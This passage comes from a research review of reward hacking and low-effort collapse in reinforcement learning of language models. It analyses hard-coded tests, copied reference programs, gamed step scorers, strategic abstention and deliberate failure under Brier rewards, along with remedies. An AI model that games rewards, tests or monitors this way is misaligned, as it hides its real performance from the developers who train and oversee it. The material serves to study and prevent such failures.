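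Before training, clear hard-coding was much rarer than incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples, but it eventually dominated. In both kinds of environment, a successful hack earned the same 3.5 points as a correct solution, including half a point for code that compiled.

The initial hacking rate did not determine when hacking took over, and some models that hacked more before training reached that point later. One likely reason is that a hack's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group. If one of 16 outputs is a hack and the other 15 are correct, all 16 get the same reward and the hack gets no reinforcement. If the other 15 compile but fail, the hack has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. Two models with the same hacking rate but different success rates can therefore learn to hack at different speeds.

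Deng and colleagues found that the learning rate, the order of problems and the number of outputs per problem also changed when hacking began, even with the same initial model. If a hack appears in 1% of outputs, a group of 16 outputs has about a 15% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has about a 47% chance. Reinforcing a hack on one problem can also make hacks more likely on other problems, and this effect is stronger for some problems than for others.

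Onset also varies by chance between runs of the same recipe. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset in five others, the average error was 23.5%.

The comparison between sizes comes from a simulator that tracks how often a model produces correct solutions, hacks and other outputs on each problem. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict the onset of hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, starting from that model's initial behaviour. The average error was 11.3%. Without one recipe that had no error, probably because hacking never took over in its runs, the average was 12.9%.

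A simulator fitted to the smaller model could predict the larger one fairly well once it had the larger model's starting behaviour. This suggests that the two models differed mainly in their starting behaviour, and that training amplified hacks similarly in both. But the test covers only two sizes from one family, and the main evaluation used the loophole that let models write their own tests.

### Harder tasks at a fixed size

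Researchers can change a model's success rate without changing its size by making the task easier or harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five large models three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For example, they made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, and the Tower of Hanoi harder by adding disks. The models could solve each puzzle honestly, read a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the rules.

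For most models and puzzles, hacking became more common as the puzzles got harder. Models also hacked less when the hack was more difficult. The hardest hack required a model to find an encrypted solution and the key to decrypt it. Both results fit the idea that models turn to a shortcut when it looks easier than the task.

This experiment involved no training, so it measures how existing models choose between a task and a shortcut rather than how reinforcement learning changes that choice. Each model also made only ten attempts at each puzzle at each level of difficulty.

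*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. Without a monitor to detect hacks, 100% of runs on a harder dataset learned to hack. On an easier dataset, 60% did, and they learned to do so later. The researchers suggest that easier problems produce more correct responses, which compete with hacks for reinforcement.

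A small model on ordinary problems may be in much the same position as a larger model on hard ones, so training it on easier problems could help without adding parameters.

### Changing only the number of trainable parameters

Adapters test capacity more directly. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a d × d weight matrix, the addition is the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, so it has 2dr trainable parameters, where r is the adapter's rank. An adapter of rank 256 therefore has 256 times as many trainable parameters as one of rank 1. All the adapters start from the same model, so their success rate before training is the same.

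Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 Stanford course report, tested five ranks and full fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The model solved mathematics problems with one of three rewards, and each combination had three runs. The table compares an outcome reward for correct answers with a process reward, in which another model scored each reasoning step without access to the correct answer:

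| Trainable parameters | Final accuracy, outcome reward | Peak accuracy, process reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| All parameters | 55.3% | 48.3% |

Accuracy before training was 37.5%. With the outcome reward, accuracy improved at every rank, and training more parameters gave no clear benefit. With the process reward, accuracy rose at first, then collapsed to about zero by steps 60 to 80 at every rank and when all parameters were trainable.

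The process reward gave the model points for each step, whether or not the response reached an answer. Because the training code added up the rewards from later steps, responses with many steps could receive very large advantages. The model wrote more and more steps until it ran out of space and stopped giving final answers.

The order of events supports this explanation. The spread of the advantages peaked at about step 28 on average, before responses became very long. Length reached its limit at about step 70, and accuracy had collapsed by about step 79. A third reward compared every token with the output of a larger teacher model. This reward also made responses longer, but accuracy stayed stable because the teacher's responses ended in answers.

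Gernitis found that changing the reward mattered much more than changing the number of trainable parameters. The test set had only 100 problems, so each accuracy is uncertain by about five percentage points, and the experiment could have missed small benefits from a higher rank. The collapse also depended on counting every new line as a separate step, which created many steps to reward.

More trainable parameters can make training less stable. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested adapters with ranks from 1 to 256 on Qwen3-8B and found that high-rank adapters collapsed during GRPO on difficult mathematics problems. The collapsed adapters used only a small part of their available rank. This comparison used a single random seed, and the researchers do not describe the collapse as reward hacking.

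Adapter experiments measure how much training can change a model but not how much knowledge the original model contains, because even with a rank-1 adapter, the model still uses all its fixed weights. A model with fewer total parameters might lack knowledge or skills that an adapter could not easily add.

### Separating size from success rate

Experiments that compare model sizes usually give every model the same tasks, and larger models tend to solve more of them before reinforcement learning begins. If the larger models then hack less, the cause could be their greater capacity or their higher initial success rate.

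Models from different families differ in more than size, for example in their training data and earlier instruction training. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on evaluating AI safety, does not infer a general effect of size from hacking rates in different models.

A better experiment would match success rates across sizes. For example, researchers could take models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters from the same family and choose two sets of questions for each model, one that it answers correctly 30% of the time and one that it answers correctly 70% of the time. They could then train all four combinations of model and question set with a penalty of λ = 1, which puts break-even accuracy at 50%.

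If success rate is the main cause, both models should mostly refuse at a 30% success rate and mostly answer at 70%. If low capacity has its own effect, the smaller model should refuse more than the larger one at the same success rate. The comparison would need several runs of each combination of model and success rate, since whether a run collapses can depend on chance.

Researchers would have to measure success rates carefully. If they chose questions based on only eight attempts at each, a question that the model really solves 15% of the time would appear to have a success rate above 30% about one time in ten. A second set of attempts after the selection would give a less biased estimate. They would also need to check how often each model uses shortcuts before training and how well it can identify the questions it can answer.

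Matching in this way gives the smaller model easier questions, which could affect the result. A second comparison could use the same questions for both models and give the smaller one a warm start until its success rate matches the larger one's. Bottman and Oblomkov tested part of this idea by raising one model's success rate without changing its size, and the runs that had previously failed then survived. Repeating that test at several sizes would show whether smaller models need a higher success rate to avoid collapse.

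## Reports from individual training runs

Many reports of low-effort policies describe a single training run, often one that failed while the researchers were working on something else. These reports describe in detail what the model wrote and how its reward changed, but few include a second run for comparison.

Low effort in these runs comes from either avoidance or breakdown. In avoidance, the model does less of the task while the reward holds steady or rises. In breakdown, training stops improving the policy or damages it, and the reward ends well below what the model could have earned. The final outputs can look the same, so distinguishing the two requires checking what happened during training.

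### Runs in which the reward held or rose

Liu and colleagues trained content moderation models whose explanations shrank to fewer than 50 words, a mild case of avoidance. The reward covered only the label because no program can check the reasoning behind a moderation decision the way a compiler checks code.

Shorter explanations can lower the measured error rate without making the model more reliable. For example, if 5% of a model's factual statements are wrong, an explanation with ten statements has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with two statements has a 10% chance.

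Models given a warm start with supervised training before reinforcement learning wrote plausible, well-organized explanations that fitted the correct label but contained more factual errors. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning strayed from their instructions instead.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models to predict which of two research ideas would score higher on a benchmark. Reinforcement learning without a warm start consistently produced reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, so they first trained the models on worked examples of reasoning.

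When a model has to choose between two ideas, a reward for the right choice does little to reinforce reasoning, because a blind guess is right about half the time. Supervised training on the labels, without reasoning, reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 71.35% for models that reasoned first. A model can therefore do well on this task without reasoning, though the result does not prove that reasoning lowers accuracy, because the training methods also differed.

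*Reward Under Attack* reports a more extreme case from training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. The only reward came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model that scores each step of a solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy gave the same response every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

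This scorer looks for the first wrong step, and the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward for the whole response. Adding a step could therefore lower the reward but rarely raise it. If each step from a weak model had a 90% chance of passing, all the steps in a ten-step solution would pass only 35% of the time, while a harmless opening sentence would almost always pass. The scores also depended little on the question, since deleting it from the scorer's input lowered the average score by only 0.07.

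Reinforcement learning raised this scorer's scores by removing text, which an earlier test of its robustness had not tried. In that test, the researchers searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when added to them. The scorer appeared robust because even the best 100-token string lowered the average score from 0.658 to 0.437.

The researchers also trained the same policy, at the same size, against another scorer, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, which estimates how likely a solution is to succeed. The policy had written almost nothing in the earlier run, but with this scorer it learned to write long, elaborate but flawed reasoning. Since the policy's size hadn't changed, the difference in length came from the choice of scorer. To measure how much of the reward came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics.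 The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so style accounted for about 43% of the gain from training.

Rewarding format alone can make a model lose much of an ability it already has. In one run, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on school maths problems with a reward only for putting its answer inside the right tags. Over 100 steps, its format score rose from 0.438 to 1.000 and its accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the loss had occurred by step 20, when its format score was 0.968 and its accuracy was 0.060.

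The same model improved at both skills when accuracy made up 70% of the reward and format 30%. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format from 0.390 to 0.838, so the model had enough capacity to learn both. Each reward was tested in only one run, so the modest gain in accuracy could be noise, but the fall to 0.025 is much too large to be noise.

### Side effects of a length penalty

A length penalty can encourage shortcuts on tasks outside the training set. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on maths problems with the reward

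accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, α sets the strength of the penalty, σ is the logistic function, and z is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response in its group. At α = 0.4, a correct response gets a reward of 0.89 if it is one standard deviation shorter than average and 0.71 if it is one standard deviation longer. The shorter response therefore has the higher expected reward if its success rate is more than about 79% of the longer one's.

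The researchers then gave the model a 2,500-token text with one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, the model checked every word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 training steps with the length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of its failures, it had judged whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors. When prompted to think step by step, it checked every word again.

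If the training reward had applied to this test, the shortcut could have earned more than the more accurate approach. At the response lengths above, 94% accuracy earns 0.94 × 0.71 = 0.67, while the shortcut's 84% earns 0.84 × 0.89 = 0.75. The ten-point difference in accuracy is only moderately reliable because the test used 100 attempts per model.

A version with a stronger penalty also left programming tasks unfinished. Each task was to move one function out of a class and return the complete code. On two of them, the model often made the change but stopped before copying the rest of the class, which needed no editing. Performance recovered fully when the researchers reordered the code so that a later part needed editing. The model was skipping routine copying rather than the difficult part of the task, but the resulting file would still have been broken.

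Neither result amounts to collapse. Accuracy on a recent set of competition problems held steady during training, and the researchers saw no degenerate outputs.

### Copying the reference program

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task came with a working reference program written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model had to produce its own faster version. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned

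0.3 + (reference running time / kernel running time)

In early experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often used the reference program instead of writing a kernel. It copied the program, wrapped it in error-handling code or inherited its methods. Baronio and colleagues think these copies were probably the only outputs that earned any reward, because the model could rarely write a correct kernel. GRPO's normalization then strongly reinforced the copies.

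The low success rate is a convincing explanation for the copying, but the score also directly favoured it. A copy runs at about the same speed as the reference, so it would earn about 1.3, while a correct kernel that takes twice as long earns 0.8. A model that could write correct but slow kernels would therefore have earned more by copying, unless the scorer rejected copies.

Baronio and colleagues switched to a larger model, QwQ-32B, which also hacked the reward, though less completely. On tasks that required combining several operations into one kernel, it rewrote the simple operations and left the computationally heavy ones to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. Their final setup had both a larger model and stricter checks, so we cannot tell from its success how much the larger size helped.

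They also tried giving credit for intermediate goals, such as code that compiles. Models then optimized for those goals and produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. This resembles what happens with a format reward, since it is much easier to write code that compiles than code that is correct.

### Runs that stalled or broke down

The slide-making run has features of both avoidance and breakdown. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam logged the reward throughout training:

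| Training steps | Average reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −0.750 |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | −0.625 |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −0.250 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.063 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | 0.000 |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | 0.000 |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0.000 |

The model still made slides well at step 200, but the version saved at step 300 completed none of its assignments. It made two productive tool calls and spent its other 33 turns reviewing the deck. The average reward nevertheless kept rising for at least another hundred steps.

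During training, a tool call that the program could not read earned −2, and a readable call that failed earned −1. The average reward rose toward zero because reviews, which could not fail, replaced calls that could fail. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam attribute the highest rewards, 0.000, to reviews that left the deck unchanged.

Seen this way, the run is a case of avoidance, much like a model that refuses every question under a penalty rule. If a call to make a slide earns 0.1 when it works and −1 when it fails, it earns more on average than a review only if it works more than 91% of the time. But the model's final reward was also far below the reward for a finished deck, and in that sense training broke down.

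The small group size made the problem worse. With only two outputs per prompt, GRPO's normalization gave the higher-reward output an advantage of +1 and the other −1 whenever their rewards differed even slightly.

A separate run on three expert demonstrations instead of 48 did not collapse, but it lasted only 200 steps, and the run on 48 had not collapsed by then either. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the choice of demonstrations made a difference.

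Mukherjee's *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward was the negative of the distance between the output's length and 20 characters, so any 20-character string earned the maximum of 0. The model instead filled its 256-token limit with random numbers. Before it had seen 1% of the data, all eight outputs in each group had the same length and therefore the same reward, which left every advantage at zero.

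This odd result may have occurred because the reward depended on the number of characters, while the length limit was set in tokens. An ordinary English text of 256 tokens has roughly 1,000 characters and would receive a reward of about −980. A text of 256 single-digit tokens has 256 characters and would receive −236. A model that always writes up to the limit can therefore increase its reward by switching to digits, without learning when to stop.

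"Breakdown" describes the result better than Mukherjee's term, "reward hacking", because a short phrase followed by a stop would have received a much higher reward than −236. The outputs became identical before training could reinforce such a response, and after that the reward had no effect.

The KL penalty did not restore useful outputs. The KL divergence from the starting model rose as the outputs became repetitive. Once every advantage was zero, the KL penalty was the only term left in the objective, and the divergence fell to about 0.05 and stayed there, but the reward remained flat. Outputs can be nonsense even when the divergence is small, because once a text contains a long string of digits, the starting model may also be likely to continue with more digits.

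Mukherjee suggests fixes including a larger model, a better prompt, a shorter output limit and a stronger anchor, but tests none of them. The model's small size is unlikely to be the cause, since the reward did not require the 20 characters to make sense.

### An arithmetic run that kept its learning signal

Gupta, in *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, tested whether small models stop improving because their training groups become uniform. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After a warm start, Gupta trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 steps with RLOO in groups of eight. A correct answer earned 1, a readable but wrong answer earned 0.1, and a response with no readable answer earned 0.

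The share of uniform groups stayed at about 28% throughout, but the reason for the uniformity changed. At the start, 96% of the uniform groups contained only readable wrong answers. By the end, 84% contained only correct answers, so most of the missing signal came from puzzles the model had already mastered. The average reward rose from 0.31 to 0.56 over the same period.

A model can therefore improve even when a high share of groups are uniform. In another Countdown run, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and groups of four, the share of uniform groups rose from about 22% to 60% in 100 steps while accuracy improved.

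Gupta did find a different problem, which was that responses with no readable answer rose from 2% to 26% of the total. Gupta first thought they were a way of saying "I don't know", then examined 2,735 of them. 97.7% ended within five tokens of the 1,024-token limit, and none ended with the marker that normally closes a response. Correct responses averaged 338 tokens. The model was still trying combinations of numbers when it reached the limit.

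These unfinished searches were more common on the harder puzzles. On a separate set of practice puzzles, the final model gave no answer in 16% of attempts with three numbers and 42% of attempts with four. Its accuracy was 52% with three numbers and 19% with four.

This run also provides some of the best evidence of a limit on what a small model can learn. Under each of five training conditions, the model failed to solve the same 11 of 50 test puzzles in 64 attempts, and all 11 required multiplication or division. The model could recognize that 78/39 = 2 but did not use such steps in a longer solution. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy from 28% to 56%. However, the trained model solved 76% of the puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, and the warm-started model had solved the same share in 16 attempts.

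Gupta concludes that the model had reached the limit of its capability. That may be right, but the experiment did not include a larger model, so it is unclear whether the 0.5-billion-parameter model had too few parameters for these puzzles or had seen too few examples of multi-step multiplication and division. Training it further on its own correct solutions that used those operations did not help, but those solutions covered only puzzles it had already solved.

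### A length limit that looked like abstention

Missing answers alone are not enough to identify a model's policy. Sahoo and Shenk describe their model's behaviour in the legal run as "strategic abstention", but judging from their own training logs, the output limit may have cut off the answers.

The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training and ended at exactly the 256-token limit, although the reward would have kept rising with length up to about 308 words. The prompt told the model to put its answer on the last line, which a length limit cuts off first.

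Sahoo and Shenk also prove that a policy that never answers is optimal for their reward. However, the proof assumes that a response can have the same length, citations and jargon with or without an answer line. Under that assumption, adding an answer to a long response doesn't lower the reward, so leaving it out doesn't help. Leaving it out can help when the response is near the output limit, because the answer line takes up space that could hold more rewarded text. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model learned to avoid committing itself.

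The accuracy of the remaining answers is inconclusive. On the main test set, the trained model answered about 35 questions and got 65.7% of them right, compared with 55.6% before training. On a smaller test set, it answered only five questions and got one right.

The change was also hard to see in their running measure of correctness, which gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the main test set, the untrained model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40%, for an average of 0.10. After training, it was right 7.2% of the time and wrong 3.7%, for an average of about 0.035. The score barely moved even though the model had stopped answering most questions, because guessing on yes-or-no questions and not answering both average close to zero.

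Giving the trained model a longer output limit would help show whether the old limit was cutting off its answers or the model has learned not to answer. It would go on to answer in the first case and end its response without answering in the second. Sahoo and Shenk propose this test but have not run it.

Gupta ran the equivalent test on Countdown by doubling the token limit to 2,048. About 22% of responses still had no answer, and these averaged 1,890 tokens. Accuracy on a single attempt fell from 56% to 48%, and the model still solved none of the 11 previously unsolved puzzles. The limit was cutting Countdown responses short, but raising it did not help because the model's search was failing.

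### Telling avoidance from breakdown in the logs

No single measurement separates avoidance from breakdown, but four taken together usually narrow it down:

| Measurement | Typical of avoidance | Typical of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Rises, or stays high | Falls, or sticks well below what an honest attempt would earn |
| Spread of rewards within groups | Shrinks as outputs settle on one that scores well | Reaches zero while the reward is still low |
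| Output length | Settles at a length the reward favours, and responses end normally | Runs into the limit, often with repetition |
| Accuracy on held-out tasks | Falls because attempts stop, while forced answers stay accurate | Falls even when the model has to answer |

A reward is hard to interpret without knowing what a model would earn by doing nothing. In the slide-making run, an average of −0.1 was a large improvement on −0.95, but a model that only reviewed empty decks could reach 0. Before training, developers can find this baseline by scoring a blank response, a refusal and a harmless tool call. They can also score a few good solutions to see how much higher the reward could go.

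The spread of rewards is also ambiguous unless the reward level is known. The spread was zero both when the step-scored model repeated its opening sentence for a reward of 1.0 and when the summary model wrote digits for a reward of about −236. It is also zero when a model always solves a puzzle. Gupta logged groups with identical rewards separately by outcome, which distinguishes mastery from failure.

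Rewards can also vary widely when a policy has nearly collapsed. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam first took the varied rewards around step 300 as a sign that the model was still exploring. When they tested the saved model, they found that the policy had nearly collapsed and that the variety was left over from the starting model's behaviour.

Checking response lengths also requires checking how each response ended. A response that closes with the normal end marker is complete, even if it is short, but one that stops at the length limit was cut off. If a scorer finds no answer in a cut-off response, the model might still have given one with more room. In both the legal and Countdown runs, the models appeared to be abstaining until the researchers examined response lengths.

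Accuracy on held-out tasks is easiest to interpret when it is split into the share of tasks the model answers and its accuracy on those answers. The decoding method should also stay the same between tests. After one run with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on school maths, accuracy had risen from 0.265 to 0.325 with random sampling but fallen from 0.46 to 0.32 when the model always chose the most likely next token. The second comparison used only 50 problems, so part of the fall may be due to chance, but a developer who switched methods between tests could conclude either that accuracy had risen or that it had fallen.

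A monitoring score needs to measure something the reward does not. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to flag text that merely sounded like a lawyer's, but it used the same features as the reward and in practice depended mostly on length. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones.

Small changes in wording can give earlier warning of breakdown. QwQ-32B normally begins its reasoning with "Okay,", but Baronio and colleagues noticed odd variants such as "Okay Amigos" during training. The share of unusual openings began to rise around step 48, about 15 steps before the model started to write nonsense. Other models use different openings, but a developer could track any phrase that a model almost always uses at the start of training.

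### What a single run cannot show

Most of these runs used one random seed, so they show that a failure can happen but not how often it does. A recipe that collapses in only 5% of runs could still collapse the first time someone tries it. The reports are also skewed toward failures, because people are more likely to write about a run that collapsed than about one that worked.

A change made after a failure is hard to evaluate for the same reason. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter model each have a 50% chance of collapsing. If a researcher trains each once, there is a 25% chance that only the smaller one collapses, even though size has no effect. Gupta trained the baseline with two seeds, and the results differed by up to about five percentage points, so smaller effects of a change in training would be impossible to detect from one run.

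Without a larger model trained on the same task and reward, a failed run is also weak evidence of how much capacity would have been enough. It can sometimes rule out a lack of capacity as the cause. The maths model trained for format alone lost most of its accuracy within 20 steps, so, like the slide-making model, it had enough capacity for the work it stopped doing. In the cases of the 7-billion-parameter kernel writer and the unsolved Countdown puzzles, the models had never shown that they could do the task, so trying a larger model remains reasonable.

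## Trials of remedies that change the reward

A change to the reward helps only if it addresses the cause of the low effort. If the reward favours doing little, the developer has to make attempts earn more or succeed more often. If training fails to find the policy that the reward favours, the developer needs a reward that is easier to learn from, which can favour the same behaviour as before. If the scorer gives credit for work that the model has not done, the developer has to change the scorer.

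### Stating a confidence instead of refusing

Che and colleagues prevent the collapse into refusal by removing the option to refuse during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. Once the model is in use, a program withholds any answer whose confidence is below break-even accuracy.

Training uses the score

score = α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

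where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, with weight α. The rest is the Brier rule, a standard way to score probability forecasts. If the model is right with probability q, the expected score changes with c at the rate 2(q − c), so it is highest when the reported confidence equals q.

The gradient stays large even when the reported confidence is badly wrong. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time but reports a confidence of 0, the gradient is 1.8. Under the penalty rule with λ = 4.5, by contrast, the reward gradient is about 0.00005 for a model that answers the same question one time in 10,000. In simulation, the problem returned when Che and colleagues made the score flat below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the learned confidence stopped at 0.7499.

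The new score favours much the same behaviour as the penalty rule. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build a confidence reward by averaging penalty rules with different break-even accuracies, t. A model that reports a confidence of 0.7 in effect answers under every rule with t below 0.7 and abstains under the others. If each rule has weight 2(1 − t), a correct answer with reported confidence c earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one loses c². This is the same as the score above with α = 1, apart from a constant.

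The remedy therefore helps when training fails to find the policy that the reward favours. It doesn't help a model that is right 30% of the time on every question, because at λ = 1 such a model still maximises its expected reward by withholding every answer.

### Why correctness needs the larger weight

On its own, the Brier rule can reward deliberate failure. A model that is right 30% of the time and says so expects a score of 0.79, but it can get 1 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. A large enough correctness weight removes this incentive:

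| Correctness weight α | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 | Honest attempt, right 2% of the time | Honest attempt, right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0004 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.020 | 1.39 |

When the model reports its confidence accurately, the expected score rises with q at the rate α − 1 + 2q. If α is below 1, this rate is negative for small q, so the model gains by getting worse at hard questions. If α is exactly 1, the rate is zero at q = 0, and a model that almost never succeeds gains almost nothing from its first improvements. The rate is positive for every q if α is above 1, and Che and colleagues used α = 2.

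Tan and colleagues derive a slightly weaker condition: the Brier rule must not have more weight than correctness. Equal weights, which *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had proposed, satisfy it. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues ask which policy scores highest, while Che and colleagues also require that training can move a model away from a success rate of zero.

The logarithmic rule, another common way to score forecasts, fails this test at any weight. For example, if correctness has weight 1 and the logarithmic rule has weight 0.5, a model that is right 5% of the time and reports 5% confidence earns about −0.05 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns almost 0. Tan and colleagues found in experiments that models trained with unsafe rewards could learn this new low-effort policy, deliberately failing selected questions.

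### Results with the confidence score

In the simulations where the penalty rule led to no answers, the confidence score produced a policy close to the best possible one. This policy answered 44.2% of questions when the confidence signal was strong, 24.6% when it was medium and 3.4% when it was weak. All three rates were within three percentage points of the best policy's.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same mixture of easy and hard trivia that had caused the collapse. Over 8,000 steps, coverage rose from 47% to between 78 and 81% in three runs, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the model's reported confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is still poor, since reporting 50% for every question would give 0.25.

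A single run of Qwen2.5-7B did much better. Coverage started at 42%, passed 80% by step 631 and ended at 98%, with 94% accuracy and an average squared error of 0.05. Under the penalty rule, a model of the same size had refused nearly everything for about 6,000 steps.

The researchers used a linear probe to read each model's confidence from its internal state after the prompt, instead of having the model state it in words. The smaller model's probe was the main obstacle. Before training, its confidence reading passed the 82% threshold on only 47% of a set of questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

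Confidence stated in words could be harder to train. If the model samples its confidence as a token, the gradient again shrinks when one value becomes nearly certain. Che and colleagues expect the shrinking gradient to be harmless in practice because language models usually start out overconfident. They also cite evidence that stated confidence depends more on how committed a model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct.

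The experiments compared the confidence score with the penalty rule, but not with a reward for correctness alone followed by a separate calibration step. That simpler method also requires the model to answer, so by the same theory it should avoid the collapse. The results are therefore stronger evidence for removing refusal from training than for using this particular score.

### Generous pay, then a cut

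If attempts receive too little reward only because they fail too often, training can raise the success rate before the developer applies the intended reward. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend starting with a large reward for attempts that pass the checker. The developer lowers it to the intended level once the model succeeds often enough that pr/b, the average reward for an attempt divided by the reward for the easy verdict, would exceed 1 at that level.

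Their three-level Datalog runs, described earlier, tested this, using the 200-step preliminary phase as the higher-reward stage. In the 160 steps after the reward was cut, the prepared model gave the honest verdict on at least 67% of the relevant questions at every check in all three runs. When the original model trained at the lower reward from the start, that share fell to between 4 and 15% by step 40 and had recovered only to between 20 and 47% by step 160. The prepared model trained for 200 more steps in total, which may explain part of its advantage.

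On two-level Datalog, Bottman and Oblomkov trained one model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated with the original success rate (p = 0.77). By then p had risen to 0.87, so the actual ratio was 1.06. Bluffs returned after the cut and reached about 8% of answers to the relevant questions, then fell below 2%. Honesty stayed between 89 and 99%, whereas it fell steeply early in the runs that used the lower ratio from the start.

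Generous rewards without a checker worked less well. In another run, the first 100 steps used random rewards with the same initial average, and p stayed at 0.76. After the cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

This schedule is meant for rewards that favour doing little. It leaves the final reward unchanged and raises the success rate until attempting the task earns more than doing little. The same arithmetic applies to a penalty for wrong answers. At 66% accuracy, answering earns more on average than refusing if the penalty is below about 1.9, and at 77% accuracy the limit is about 3.3. A developer could therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as accuracy improves, although Bottman and Oblomkov did not test this.

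If a program can check both verdicts, the developer can reward only checked verdicts, so the scorer no longer credits work the model has not done. On Datalog, models rewarded only for valid evidence stayed 90 to 99.5% honest. Checking both verdicts isn't always possible with code, because tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right.

### Too much pay

Raising the pay for attempts has a limit, because in the programming task it eventually made the models call correct programs buggy. The table sets this loss against the gain on buggy programs. It gives the share of each kind of program that the models judged correctly, before training and after 100 steps:

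| Model | Pay ratio pr/b | Buggy programs | Correct programs | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found many more bugs than before training, but their overall accuracy in judging programs was no higher. The damage was worse earlier in training, at step 40, when the two models recognized only 13% and 30% of correct programs.

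The reward never favoured this behaviour. No input can expose a bug in a correct program, so calling it buggy always earned 0, while calling it correct earned b. The models missed the policy that the reward favoured because updates on buggy programs also changed their verdicts on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov predict that this effect takes over when

pr/b > 1 + (W₀ × c)/(s′ × W₁ × b)

Here s′ measures how strongly updates on buggy programs affect verdicts on correct ones. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier condition pr/b > 1 + κ.

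In terms of the ordinary success rate, they put this ceiling at about 2.15 to 2.2 for both models. Honesty about buggy programs rises from the start of training only when the ratio is above about 2.1, so the range of ratios that avoids both problems is very narrow. A ratio just below the ceiling seems the better choice, even if honesty dips early in training. Each result in the table comes from one run, so the ceiling's exact value is uncertain.

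### Refusing only when the evidence is missing

A model that answers questions from retrieved documents should refuse when the documents do not contain the answer. Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 to do this. Each training question came in versions with supporting documents, with both supporting and irrelevant documents, and with only irrelevant documents, where the correct response was a fixed refusal code.

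The main part of the reward added points for a correct response and subtracted the same number for a wrong answer or an unnecessary refusal. This number rose from 3 to 7 between steps 100 and 800, so that mistakes carried a smaller penalty while the model was still exploring. Smaller terms rewarded the right format and the general quality of the text.

A further term rewarded reasoning that drew on the documents. A ranking model scored how relevant the reasoning was to the question, then subtracted the score of the most relevant document. The result was positive only if the reasoning was more relevant than every single document, which encouraged the model to combine them. The table compares training with and without this term, averaged over four datasets:

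| Measure | Before training | Trained without relevance term | Trained with relevance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals when evidence is missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| Correct answers, supporting documents only | 43.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
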